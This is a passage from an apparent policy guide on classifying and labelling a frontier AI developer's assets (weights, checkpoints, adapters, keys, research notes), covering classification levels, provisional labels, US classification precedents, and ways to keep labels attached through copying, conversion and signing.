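Newhouse and colleagues regard an asset's business owner as key to classifying it. The owner might be the head of the team that trains the model for weights, or the research lead for an algorithmic insight. A high level slows down the owner's own team, which gives the owner a reason to choose a low one, so the security team should be able to overrule them. UK government bodies may add controls above the national baseline but may not go below it. A developer could similarly let any team raise a level but require a second person's approval to lower one.

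Most employees should never have to work out a level from scratch. US agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's article. They also reported 49 million derivative decisions, about 840 for each original one, in which someone applies an existing classification to new material. These figures are shaky, and the agencies' data were so poor that the oversight office has not reported government-wide totals since. Even so, the same division of labour makes sense for an AI developer. A few owners can decide how to classify each kind of asset, and staff or software can apply their decisions thousands of times a day.

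The owners need to write down their decisions. The UK government records its decisions about physical equipment, which staff don't normally mark, in documents such as a "Security Grading Guide". An AI developer can write a similar guide for its files.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells access to a closed frontier model and is training its successor. It defines its four levels as follows.

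| Level | Harm from a leak | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | None, because the company has cleared the asset for release | Anyone |
| Internal | Limited, such as embarrassment or a small cost | All staff |
| Restricted | Serious: a rival saves months on one project, or particular people suffer significant harm | Named teams |
| Highly restricted | Severe: outsiders could run a frontier or dangerous model, or copy the main methods behind it | Named individuals |

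The company has two compartments. HERON covers the weights of the company's closed frontier models and is open to the engineers who store and run them, and to a few evaluators. QUARTZ covers unpublished training methods and is open to the researchers who develop them.

The next table gives a default label for each kind of asset. The three letters rate the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability as high (H), moderate (M) or low (L). The ratings are judgements for this company, and another developer could reasonably choose differently.

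| Asset | Level and compartment | Impact | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Highly restricted, HERON | H/H/H | A thief could run the model at once |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Highly restricted, HERON | H/H/M | Late ones are nearly as capable as the final model, and a thief could continue the training |
| Optimiser state | Highly restricted, HERON | H/M/M | It helps a thief resume training and may contain a copy of the weights |
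| Fine-tuning adapters | Restricted, HERON | M/M/L | They do not work without the base model |
| Compressed copies | Highly restricted, HERON | H/H/L | They retain most of the model's ability and are easier to move |
| Training data | Restricted, no compartment | M/H/M | They may include personal or licensed material, and tampering could corrupt the model |
| Evaluation sets | Restricted, no compartment | M/H/L | Leaked questions can end up in training data and make later scores meaningless |
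| Training code | Restricted, QUARTZ | M/H/M | It contains many small improvements, but a rival would need time to use them |
| Research notes | Restricted, QUARTZ | M/L/L | They show which ideas worked and which a rival need not try |
| Encryption keys | Highly restricted, same compartment as the files they open | H/H/H | A key exposes everything it protects, and losing the only copy makes those files unreadable |

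Optimiser state is easy to underrate. It consists of extra numbers that the training software keeps so that it can adjust the weights smoothly. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two for each parameter. At 4 bytes each, a model with one trillion parameters needs

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 × 4 bytes = 8 TB,

which is four times the size of the weights in 16-bit form. These numbers alone won't run the model. However, many training systems save a more precise copy of the weights alongside them, so an engineer who treats the folder as scrap may be leaving the model itself unprotected.

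Adapters are small sets of additional weights that change a model's behaviour while leaving most of the original weights alone. One popular method, low-rank adaptation, replaces a full update to a large grid of weights with two thin grids. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000, which holds 100 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 needs only

16 × (10,000 + 10,000) = 320,000 numbers,

or 0.32% of the original. Such a file is small enough to email. Restricted is enough while the base model is secure, but an adapter that gives a publicly available model a dangerous ability should be Highly restricted, since anyone who obtained it could use it immediately.

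A typical 256-bit key is only 32 bytes but may protect terabytes of weights. If the encrypted files have already leaked, an attacker needs only the key, so the size of the weights is no defence. Under FIPS 199, key-management information needs as much protection as the most sensitive information on the system. The company should also avoid giving one person both the key and the ability to copy the encrypted files.

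The defaults for data and evaluation sets have exceptions. The exact mix of training data sources and the method for filtering them belong in QUARTZ, even if every document came from the public web. An evaluation set with detailed answers to questions about biological weapons should be Highly restricted. The company should also keep ordinary evaluation sets from its own staff who choose training data, because they might include the questions by accident.

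Some documents need both compartments. The EU code's report to the AI Office covers training plans and the security of the weights, so its label here would be Highly restricted, HERON and QUARTZ. The weights are in HERON only, although they can reveal some of the techniques behind them. Adding QUARTZ would lock out storage engineers who don't need to read about training methods. If weights leak, the company should assume that part of QUARTZ has leaked too.

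Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to match kinds of insight to particular controls, because one insight often exists in several forms at once. This is a fair objection to any table organised by file type, so the company should treat the table as defaults that an asset's content can override. For example, its training code is Restricted, but the configuration file that records the complete recipe and a slide that summarises that recipe are both Highly restricted.

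### Hard cases

If the company put all weights in the top level, small research models would overwhelm it, since a student intern might train twenty in a week. A model can be Internal if it uses public data and published methods and is weaker than models anyone can download. The owner should check each of these conditions, because a small model may not meet them. A tiny model trained with an unpublished method might reveal that method to someone who studied its weights, so it belongs in QUARTZ at Restricted or above. The virology experiment described earlier would be Highly restricted at any size.

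A model due for open release should stay Highly restricted until the company publishes it. Testers could find a problem as late as the day before release, and a leak would take away the company's option to cancel. The UK policy likewise drops security controls for information that someone has cleared for release; a plan to release it is not enough. Only the published files then become Public. The optimiser state, earlier checkpoints and any version without safety training keep their old labels. The company should also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, so that people who download them can check for tampering.

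Theft of a superseded model does less commercial harm, but the model is still as capable as it was at launch. The owner should compare it with the best model that anyone can download. If a thief would gain little over that model, Restricted may be enough, unless the old weights would reveal techniques that the company still uses and keeps secret. Regrading is worth the trouble only if more people need access. Otherwise the company can keep the existing label, or delete the model to remove the risk.

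A short note holding a major insight is the hardest to grade, because it looks trivial. Two lines in a researcher's notebook might explain how to halve the cost of training. That would save $50 million on a $100 million run, and it may save as much again on the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. A short insight is harder to protect because one person can memorise it. The owner should therefore ignore the note's length and ask whether the trick works on other models, how long it will stay useful, and how soon someone else is likely to discover it.

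By those tests the note is Highly restricted, QUARTZ, though the notebook around it is only Restricted. The researcher should move the two lines to a separate file so colleagues can keep using the notebook. The owner should also set a date to review the label, since some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks. The note can drop to Internal if the company has since launched a model whose behaviour could let outsiders infer the trick.

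## Label each asset when it is created

Default levels protect files only once someone applies them. A developer can label each file when creating it, or search for unlabelled files later and label them then. Newhouse and colleagues give two reasons for labelling early: protection starts sooner, and the asset's original metadata is still available.

Metadata matters especially for weights, because whoever classifies them has little other information. When a training job saves a checkpoint, the software has access to the project's name, the person who started the run, the training data, the parent model and the computing power used so far. A program that finds the same file a week later may have only a name like "step_48000", a size and an account that the whole team shares. Newhouse and colleagues add that good metadata helps when a new regulation forces an organisation to reconsider assets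 it already holds. For example, a developer that had recorded the computing power behind every checkpoint could have looked up which models SB 53 covered.

Copying is another reason to label early. If an engineer copies a file on Tuesday and the security team labels the original on Friday, the copy stays unlabelled. An old Pentagon marking guide, hosted by the document archive The Black Vault, similarly required staff to mark documents while creating them, because drafts written on a computer often go through several revisions.

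### What a weekly scan misses

Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every six hours and a program scans the storage once a week to label new files. Between scans, the run saves

7 × 24 ÷ 6 = 28 checkpoints.

The labelling delay ranges from almost zero for a checkpoint saved just before a scan to almost seven days for one saved just after, with an average of about 3.5 days. By the end of the week, all 28 checkpoints are unlabelled, for a total of 56 TB if each contains 2 TB of weights.

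Nightly backups make this worse. At most four of the 28 checkpoints can be newer than the latest backup, so the backup software has already copied at least 24 of them by the time the scan begins. The scan labels the originals but misses the backups unless someone has included the backup system in its search.

Daily scans cut the average delay to 12 hours and the number of unlabelled checkpoints to four, but 12 hours is still long enough for a theft or a careless transfer.

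A delay in labelling a checkpoint matters less while it stays on a locked-down cluster. The risk is greater once someone moves the file elsewhere, because without a label the next system will handle it like any other large file.

Many commercial tools label files by scanning them after they are created. For their 2026 guide, Newhouse and colleagues ran several of these tools on a network folder of 25,884 files with invented contents, to find items such as names, birthdates and passport numbers. The files were of thirteen common types, including documents, spreadsheets and images, but none were model weights, so the exercise gives little idea of how well such tools would recognise a checkpoint. A developer still needs scans to find files that escaped labelling, but it shouldn't rely on scans to label files that its own software writes.

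### Let the training job write the label

The training software can copy a label from the project's settings every time it saves. For the company in the worked example, the rule might look like this:

```
when a run saves a checkpoint:
    write the weights to a private temporary folder
    if the project has a default label:
        label = the project's default label
    else:
        label = "Highly restricted, HERON"
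        alert the security team
    attach the label, with:
        project, run, parent model, time saved,
        total compute so far, policy version,
        status = "provisional", next review event
    add the file to the register of copies
    if every step succeeded:
        move the file to shared storage
    else:
        keep it in the temporary folder and alert the run's owner
```

The job has to label the weights before moving them to shared storage. If it attached the label a minute later, a backup could copy the unlabelled file in the meantime. To keep other people and programs from seeing the file before it has a label, the backup software has to skip the temporary folder, and only the training job should be able to read that folder.

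Labelling assets at creation mainly requires engineering time. Someone has to add the rule to each training framework the company uses, and someone has to keep the project settings accurate. After that, each label takes almost no extra work.

A wrong project setting puts the same wrong label on every checkpoint in the run. No error message appears, but the mistake is fairly easy to spot by comparing the labels with the size of the run, because a model with a trillion parameters should not be labelled Internal. One change then fixes all the files that are still in place. Missing labels are harder to notice. They occur when researchers save weights with their own scripts, which bypass the labelling rule.

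### Make storage refuse unlabelled files

A storage system can reject any file that arrives without a label. The check applies no matter which program wrote the file, so it also covers files from the researcher's private script.

Refusal can be expensive. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, and it crashes because the storage system rejects a checkpoint. The team has to restart from the previous checkpoint, six hours earlier, and loses

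10,000 × $2 × 6 = $120,000

of computing. A company can avoid this by having the storage system accept the file into a quarantine area, give it the top level and alert its owner. The run continues, and nobody else can open the file until the owner has dealt with it.

Failures are obvious at first because jobs stop and engineers complain, but people may then find ways around the labelling rule. A storage system can easily check that a label is present but not that it is right, so a researcher in a hurry may write a script that marks everything Internal. Others may save to a local disk that doesn't check for labels. A sudden increase in one label, or a fall in the number of files reaching shared storage, suggests that this is happening.

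### Set a default for the folder or repository

Everything in a folder, code repository or chat channel can inherit its label. Similarly, under eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, the US federal regulation on marking classified information, each classified chat room displays the highest classification that its system allows.

Giving every file in a folder the same default label takes the least work of any method, since an owner makes one decision for thousands of files. The labels' accuracy depends on how carefully people file things. Newhouse and colleagues accept location as a good guide to classification where an organisation controls what goes where, but not where many people share a folder with few controls. A default label is therefore a good choice for a folder that only the training system can write to, but a poor choice for a team's general folder.

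Errors with this method are hard to spot. A slide containing the full training recipe gets the same Internal label as a lunch rota, and someone has to open the file to notice the mistake. Defaults that make new files public are even more dangerous and have caused leaks.

The same regulation covers databases that hold information at several levels. If a system can't work out which level applies to a search result, the result gets the highest level in the database, along with a warning that parts of it may be less sensitive. Staff may not use that marking as the basis for classifying new documents. An AI developer could likewise record whether a person or a default set each label, so that nobody later mistakes a default for a judgement about the contents.

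### Ask the author

Documents and research notes often have no project settings to copy, and their authors know best what is in them. A menu can prompt the author to choose a level before saving or sending.

The cost is staff time. If 1,000 employees each label ten documents a day and take five seconds over each, the company spends

1,000 × 10 × 5 = 50,000 seconds,

or about 14 hours of work a day. That is affordable, but five seconds is not long enough to think about a hard case.

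Inconsistent labels are the usual sign that labelling is failing. Two researchers may give different levels to notes from the same meeting, or one team may choose the first menu option for nearly everything. Checking a sample of similar documents will reveal both problems. A preselected label saves time, but many people will accept whatever it is, so the company should choose it as carefully as it would choose a folder's default label.

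It is sensible to have the training job label weights, have storage catch any it misses, and ask authors only about documents. Folder defaults can cover routine material such as meeting notes and test logs. Some files will still end up without a label, so the developer needs a rule for them. Under the US order on national security secrets, information that has a level remains classified even if the other required markings are missing. A developer could go further and have its software treat any unlabelled weights file as Highly restricted, so that a missing label leads to too much protection rather than too little.

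### Labelling a model that nobody has tested

The strongest objection to labelling at creation is that nobody knows how dangerous a new model is until someone evaluates it. A label written when the file is saved may therefore be a guess, and a guess that looks certain could mislead people more than no label.

The developer already knows how much it is spending on the training run, how large the model is, whether the training methods are secret and how earlier models of similar size performed. These facts are usually enough to judge the commercial harm from a theft. Only the harm a thief could do to outsiders remains uncertain, and for a frontier run the commercial harm alone may justify the top classification level.

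The label should also be marked as provisional, with the event that will prompt a review. US agencies have long done this with drafts, which they call working papers. Staff must date a classified working paper when they create it, mark it with the highest classification of its contents, and protect it at that level. They should destroy it once it is no longer needed. It needs the full markings of a finished document only if someone sends it outside the originating office, files it permanently or keeps it for more than 180 days. For special access programmes, which are especially secret government projects, the limit is 30 days, according to STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2025), a copy of a US military inspection list.

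Checkpoints resemble working papers, since a run produces a great many and the team deletes most of them. A 90-day run that saves every six hours produces

90 × 4 = 360 checkpoints.

Nobody could review every checkpoint from a training run separately. The owner can make one decision for the run and have software apply it to every checkpoint that still exists, except any that testers single out.

The review event has to be specific. The US regulation requires events that end a classification to be "reasonably definite and foreseeable", and gives the completion of an operation as an example. "When the first biological and cyber evaluations are complete" meets that test, but "when the team understands the model better" does not. The label also needs a date in case the event never happens, because companies cancel runs and postpone evaluations.

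For the example company, the review events might be these:

| Event | What the owner learns | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| The run stops early | The final computing total, and how far the model got | Delete the checkpoints, or lower the level if the model is weak and its methods are public |
| Capability evaluations finish | Whether the model could help someone cause serious harm | Confirm the level, or change it and record the test |
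| Someone proposes to train the model on dangerous material | The model may soon gain a new ability | Raise the level before the new run saves its first checkpoint |
| 30 days pass with no other event | Nobody has reviewed the label | Keep the level and alert the owner's manager |

The last row departs from US practice. Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), requires officials to set a date or event for declassification when they first classify something. Once it arrives, the information is declassified automatically. This prevents information from staying secret because officials forgot about it. The same rule for weights could remove protection from a dangerous model because an evaluator was away when the date arrived. A missed deadline should lead to a complaint, and only a person should be able to lower the level.

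Evaluators also need access to a model while its label is provisional. If the top level excludes them, the company can't get the results it needs to review the label. The owner should add evaluators to the compartment before the run begins.

A developer may be unable to put a test result in an ordinary label if the result is classified. The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that receives a classified result could record in the label that a review took place and the level it led to, and keep the reason in a system approved for government secrets.

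### High or low when in doubt

A provisional label still needs a starting level, and US presidents have disagreed about whether to choose the higher or lower one when in doubt. Under Ronald Reagan, the White House's *National Security Information* (1982) required officials to protect information as if it were classified when they had reasonable doubt about whether to classify it, and to use the higher level when they were unsure of the level. An official with the proper authority then had 30 days to decide.

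Many news outlets called this a presumption of secrecy. The Justice Department disagreed, because the rule protected information only until someone resolved the doubt. A provisional label works in much the same way.

Bill Clinton reversed the rule in 1995, according to Kosar's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (2009). Officials with "significant doubt" now had to leave information unclassified or choose the lower level. George W. Bush removed both provisions in 2003, and Barack Obama's 2009 order restored them. That order is still in force, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the director of ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system.

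However, the current order doesn't apply the lower level in every uncertain case. An employee or contractor without authority to classify who creates information that seems to need classification must protect it at once and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide. The lower level applies when an official has considered the information and still has significant doubt. An untested model is more like the contractor's information, since nobody with the relevant knowledge has examined it yet, so even the current US rules offer some support for starting with a high label.

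The order requires officials to mark information as soon as they classify it, but it doesn't require them to make that decision when someone creates a document. The marking must show the classification level, who classified the information, the office it came from, when the classification ends and a short reason. A developer that wants labels at creation has to decide the classification in advance, through project settings or a default.

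There is little evidence on how much the rule for doubtful cases changes behaviour. In 1985, while Reagan's rule was in force, a Defense Department commission concluded that officials classified too much information, and much of it at too high a level. But the Knight First Amendment Institute still described "rampant" overclassification in 2026, under the opposite rule. Perhaps officials rarely feel enough doubt to apply either rule. Kosar points out that Clinton's order did not explain what "significant" doubt meant.

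Governments also have a reason to err low that companies mostly lack, because citizens need information to hold officials to account. A company mainly has to weigh the cost of slower work against the cost of a theft. Suppose evaluation results are two weeks away. If the model turns out to be harmless, the top level will have wasted $50,000 of staff time. If the model is dangerous, a lower level would have raised the chance of theft over those two weeks by 1 in 10,000, and a theft would do $1 billion of harm. Let *p* be the probability that the model belongs in the top level. The expected costs are

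starting high: (1 − *p*) × $50,000

starting low: *p* × (1 ÷ 10,000) × $1,000,000,000 = *p* × $100,000.

Starting at the higher level costs less when *p* is more than one third. If the lower level raised the chance of theft by 1 in 1,000 instead, the threshold would fall to about 5%. These figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate any of them, but they show why one default doesn't suit every project. The value of *p* is well above both thresholds for a frontier run and probably below both for an intern's small model trained on public data with published methods.

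The calculation leaves out one advantage of starting with a high label, which is that the company can correct the mistake by opening up the model if it proves harmless. If the label starts at Internal and the tests go badly, raising it does nothing about copies that employees have already taken elsewhere.

If new assets start with a high label and owners never review them, the top level gradually fills with harmless files and staff stop taking it seriously. A company that can't keep up with its reviews should give fewer projects a high default or delete more checkpoints.

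### Secret from birth

US atomic energy law is the extreme case of labelling at creation. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls it the most notable exception to a classification system that otherwise rests almost entirely on executive orders. The law defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has specifically released. Lawyers call this data "born secret" or "born classified" because it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen who has never worked for the government.

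The idea dates from the Manhattan Project. According to Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, all of the project's atomic energy information was born classified, and officials gave little thought to classification principles until they considered releasing some of it near the end of World War II. Quist writes that Congress then kept the project's rigid controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

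The doctrine's main test in court came in 1979, when the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government's lawyers argued that it made no difference if some of the material was Morland's own work. The New York Law Journal quotes them as explaining that Congress wanted to keep sensitive information from getting out before the government could assess its importance. A similar argument supports giving an untested model a provisional label.

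A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the case ended without settling whether the doctrine was lawful. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) emphasises that Morland had worked from unclassified material. Critics object that the doctrine can make it a crime to discuss information that is already public, and that it applies to people who never agreed to keep government secrets. The doctrine was controversial enough that a congressional committee devoted part of *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House of Representatives, 1980) to atomic energy data.

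A company's default label raises fewer problems of this kind because it covers the company's own files and binds only people who have agreed to the company's rules. But the company can still repeat two of the doctrine's mistakes. One is to restrict information without planning how to lift the restriction. US regulations forbid automatic declassification of documents that contain Restricted Data, so the secrecy lasts until the Department of Energy acts. A developer should write down what would justify a lower level before it applies its first default label, while it has no backlog of labelled files to defend.

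The other mistake is to label too much as sensitive. If a company labels every note about training methods QUARTZ, the label will cover techniques from published papers, and colleagues will hesitate to discuss ideas that any competitor can look up. The menu for research notes could let the author cite a public source and choose Internal, provided that the note doesn't also reveal which published ideas the company has found to work.

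## Attach the label so that it survives copying and conversion

Converting a checkpoint to another format can remove the label that the training job attached when saving it. This is why NIST ranks keeping labels attached among the hardest parts of classification. A developer can store a label inside the file, beside it in the storage system, in a central catalogue or in a signed statement. These methods fail in different circumstances, so important weights need more than one.

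### Inside the file

Safetensors, a common file format for weights, starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of numbers in the file, with its type, shape and position. It can also contain a field for free text, where the example company might write:

```
"__metadata__": {
    "format": "pt",
    "classification": "Highly restricted",
    "compartment": "HERON",
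    "status": "provisional",
    "policy_version": "7"
}
```

A program can read this label without opening the weights. Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing models, and its page *Metadata Parsing* shows how to fetch a header over a network with two small requests. A scanner could therefore check a 2 TB file in seconds. In the page's GPT-2 example, the field records only the file format, so a developer has to add the classification.

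Renaming, copying or uploading a file preserves its header, but programs that write a new file often don't. The usual function for loading safetensors files returns the weights without the header's free-text field, so a script that loads a model and saves it again drops the label unless the script explicitly copies it.

Anyone who can write to the file can change the label. Even an authorised change is awkward, because the header is at the start of the file and a longer label would shift the two terabytes of weights after it. The format allows blank spaces at the end of the header, so the company can leave room for later edits.

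A header label stays with the file, so a thief can ignore it but can also read it, which is a good reason to use a codeword instead of a description. If the company encrypts the whole file before storing it, however, storage software can't read the label without the key.

### Beside the file

Most filesystems can store small notes about a file separately from its contents. On Linux these are called extended attributes, and some security software can act on them. The security team can change a label stored this way without altering the weights. Anyone else with permission to write to the file can also change it, unless the team uses an attribute type that Linux reserves for administrators.

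Attributes survive renaming, but the basic Linux copy command drops them unless the user sets an option to keep them. Many backup and archiving programs need a similar option, and some portable drives use a format that cannot store attributes. As a result, a label stored as an attribute rarely reaches another organisation.

Cloud storage services let users attach tags to a file, such as "classification = highly-restricted". An administrator can usually let someone read a file without letting them change its tags, which makes tags harder to tamper with than headers. A copy of the file within the same service may keep its tags, depending on the command and the user's permissions. A download contains only the file, so weights saved to a laptop lose their tags.

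### In a central catalogue

A catalogue can identify a file by its hash, a short value that software calculates from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single bit changes it. If someone renames a checkpoint and moves it to another server, a program can still hash it and look up its label.

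The catalogue and the register of copies can be one database, with an entry for each hash that lists where the file exists. Only the people who run the database can change a label, and one edit regrades every identical copy. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners in four countries, recommends tracking training data in a signed database where users add entries instead of overwriting old ones. A label catalogue could work the same way, which would make an unannounced downgrade easy to spot.

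The catalogue doesn't recognise a file after even a trivial change. Outsiders can't use it either, unless the company gives them access.

### Bind the label to the weights with a signature

Digital signatures can show that a label is genuine and belongs to a particular file. An ordinary signature covers only the file. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software, describes a more general method in which someone signs a statement about the file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, applies this method to models. In one type of statement it allows, a named signer says that a model has some property. Its example is a test score, but the property could equally be a label such as "Highly restricted, HERON".

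For a checkpoint, the process has four steps:

1. The training job hashes every file in the model, including the configuration.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the file names and hashes, and adds the label, the policy version and the date.
3. It signs the whole statement with a private key and saves the result as a separate file.
4. Before loading the weights, a program checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the company trusts the signer to issue labels. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

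In symbols, with *H* for the hash function:

signature = Sign(private key, [*H*(file 1), …, *H*(file *n*), label]).

The hashes and the label have to be in the same signed statement. If the job signed them separately, an attacker could copy a genuine Public label from a released model to an unreleased one, and both signatures would still verify.

Hashing takes time. A machine that processes 2 GB a second needs

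2,000 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes, for 2 TB of weights. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests hashing files in parallel and splitting very large ones into portions. Twenty machines could finish in 50 seconds if the storage system can keep up.

Armed forces already use this approach for messages and documents. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) aims to make organisations attach metadata consistently throughout an asset's life, with bindings of different strengths. According to Isode (2026), which sells military messaging software, the signature is optional and lets the recipient check that the label is valid, that it belongs to the data and that nobody has changed the data since.

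### What model-signing tools can do now

Model signing for AI developed mainly to stop tampering. Google (2025) points out that people can't inspect a model's weights, so an attacker could alter them and affect everyone who uses the model. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, released version 1.0 of a signing tool in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the tool's format that June. The format has an optional section for custom fields, which would suit a classification label, but support for that section was still to come.

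A developer does not have to wait for it. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a proposal on a software project's discussion page, ralphbean suggests keeping all of a model's signed statements in one file. Each statement would refer to the model by a single hash calculated from the manifest, and producers could add their own types of statement. A company could define a "classification" statement and append a new one whenever it regrades the model.

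The best-known use of the format is to protect public models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that since March 2025 the company has signed all its own models in its online catalogue just before publishing them. Signing at that stage is too late for a secrecy label. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication.

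The signing key needs strong protection, since anyone who has it can issue false labels. *Model Signing*, the tool's own documentation, says the tool supports dedicated hardware devices for keys. The tool also supports Sigstore, a service that spares staff from managing long-lived keys. Sigstore's public version publishes a record of each signature, which could reveal that an unreleased model exists, so a developer should sign secret weights with its own keys or a private copy of the service.

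### What a signature cannot do

Anyone with a copy of the weights can delete the signed statement, and the model will run as before. Under ralphbean's proposal, a company receiving a model may keep all, some or none of the statements that came with it. A signature doesn't prevent copying either. It helps only on machines set up to check labels and refuse files without them.

A signature also can't make a label correct. If the project settings are wrong, the training job will sign the wrong label. The NSA similarly says that signed metadata for images and other media shows where the content came from but can't establish that it is true.

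Old labels are a less obvious weakness. Suppose a company signs a statement labelling a model Internal in March, then signs another in May raising it to Highly restricted after tests reveal a dangerous ability. The March statement is still genuine and matches the weights, so an employee who wants to avoid the new rules could delete the May statement and present the old one. The loading program therefore has to check the catalogue for the latest label or reject expired statements.

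### One checkpoint, from saving to compression

Suppose the example company saves a checkpoint with 2 TB of weights in its training software's own format. The job writes the label into the file, sets a filesystem attribute, adds the hash to the catalogue and signs a statement.

An engineer then runs one routine command to convert the checkpoint to safetensors for the evaluation team. The result is a complete copy of the model with no label. The weights keep their values, but their arrangement in the file changes, and so does the hash. The catalogue has no entry for the new hash, and the old signature doesn't match it. The converter writes a new header without the label and doesn't copy the old file's attributes.

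Next, the engineer splits the model into shards, which are smaller files that are easier to move and load. At 50 GB each, there are

2,000 GB ÷ 50 GB = 40 shards.

All 40 shard headers need the label. The index file records which weights are in which shard, and Hugging Face's *Interface* lists an optional metadata field in it. That field could hold one label for all the shards, but anyone who copied a single shard would leave the label behind.

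Suppose the company has noticed the problem and labelled and signed the shards. Uploading them to cloud storage doesn't alter their contents, so the headers, hashes and signature still work. The filesystem attributes disappear unless the upload program turns them into tags. The signature can also be lost because it is a separate file stored alongside the model, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. A command that uploads only files ending in ".safetensors" will skip the signature.

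Packing the shards into a compressed archive hides their headers and produces a file with a new hash, so the archive needs its own label. Unpacking it restores the original bytes, and the old labels work again. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a group that sets standards for tracing digital content, suggests linking the compressed file to the unpacked dataset by listing it as an "ingredient" in the dataset's signed record.

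Quantization changes the weights' values, and nobody can recover the original files from the smaller version. In a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, Sharif proposes signing both the full-precision and quantized weights. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise calls for a new signature on every altered version.

| Place | What it survives | Where it disappears | What restores it |
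|---|---|---|---|
| File header | Renaming, copying, upload | Conversion, splitting and quantization; an archive hides it | A converter that writes the label in every new header |
| Filesystem attribute | Renaming | Conversion, splitting, upload and quantization; many copies and archives | A catalogue lookup; an upload program that turns attributes into tags |
| Cloud tag | Some copies within the same service | Download; any new file made from the old one | A rule that tags each new file from the catalogue |
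| Catalogue entry | Renaming, copying, upload | Conversion, splitting, archiving and quantization | A new entry that names the parent file |
| Signed statement | Renaming, copying and upload, if the statement goes too | Conversion, splitting, archiving and quantization; deletion of the statement | A new signature, after a check of the parent's |

The most useful fix is a shared conversion tool. It would verify the original file's label, then write, register and sign the same label for the new version before releasing the file. The company should treat the catalogue as the authority and the header as a backup that travels with the weights. If their labels differ, software can apply the higher level and alert the owner. Researchers who convert files with their own scripts will still produce unlabelled copies.

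### Documents with parts at different levels

A single label is often too crude for a document. A report on a new model might contain a Public summary, Restricted test results and a Highly restricted description of the training method. Governments use portion marking, which gives each paragraph or section its own level. The whole document takes the highest level of any portion and the compartments of every portion, as under the high-water mark rule.

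Portion marks let a colleague see that the summary is safe to share. They take more work to apply, and a paragraph can lose its mark when someone pastes it into a chat. NATO's standard can attach separate labels to different parts of one file, according to Isode, but the recipient's software has to be able to read them. Newhouse and colleagues list portion marking as another difficulty in keeping labels attached. Putting the training method in a separate file is usually simpler for an AI developer.

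The same approach makes no sense for weights. One shard may be useless alone, but a thief can collect the others later, so every shard should have the model's full label.

### When two organisations use different schemes

Developers send sensitive files to outside evaluators, cloud companies and governments, each with its own classification levels. Newhouse and colleagues warn in their 2026 guide that an organisation loses control of data once it shares them. If the developer and the recipient agree on labels beforehand, the recipient is more likely to protect the files properly.

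The guide demonstrates the problem with email. The team created two fictional organisations with separate mail servers and slightly different schemes:

| Rank | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Releasable | Releasable |
| 2 | Low | Low |
| 3 | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | High | High |
| 5 | Internal Use Only | Very High |
| 6 | None | Not Publicly Releasable |

The sender chose a level from a menu in Microsoft Outlook. An add-in then wrote it at the top and bottom of the message, where people could see it, and in the hidden header, where software could read it. If the sender attached a labelled document, the add-in used the document's level as the minimum for the email, which prevented anyone from sending a High attachment in an email labelled Low.

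The guide doesn't include a table for converting one scheme to the other, and writing one is harder than it looks. The first four names match, but the organisations would still have to check that they mean the same harm by "High". A has only one level left, Internal Use Only, for B's top two, Very High and Not Publicly Releasable. If A maps both to Internal Use Only, a Very High message that B sends and A returns could come back as Not Publicly Releasable, the nearest match in B's scheme. That is one level higher, though nobody decided to raise it. If A instead maps Very High to High, the message would come back one level too low.

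A can avoid this by keeping the original label beside its own. Newhouse and colleagues recommend prefixing the original label with its source, as in "B: Very High". When the message returns, B can read its own label and ignore the translation.

Software can convert labels once people have agreed on what they mean. Isode describes policy files that list the local equivalent of each foreign label. In another of the guide's demonstrations, one company's tool read labels from a rival's tool in office documents, and could translate low, medium and high into levels such as Restricted and Confidential. The project didn't focus on handling errors, so it didn't estimate how often such translations go wrong.

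Compartments are harder to translate than levels, because an outside evaluator won't know what a compartment name like HERON means. NATO labels can include a field that lists the countries allowed to receive the information, which any recipient can understand. A developer sending weights to a testing firm could similarly name the people who may open them, in both the label and the contract.

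## Make labels control access and movement

Even a label that survives every copy and conversion protects a file only if software reads and enforces it. Without that software, an engineer can open a file marked "Highly restricted, HERON" as easily as any other. The software can block attempts to open the file or move it. For weights, a company can also build barriers that work even when the label is missing or wrong, which raises the question of how much the label adds.

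### One request to read a weights file

Suppose an evaluator at the example company wants to test a new checkpoint, which the company keeps encrypted in central storage. She starts the test from her work laptop.

1. She signs in with a password and a hardware security key, which establishes who she is.
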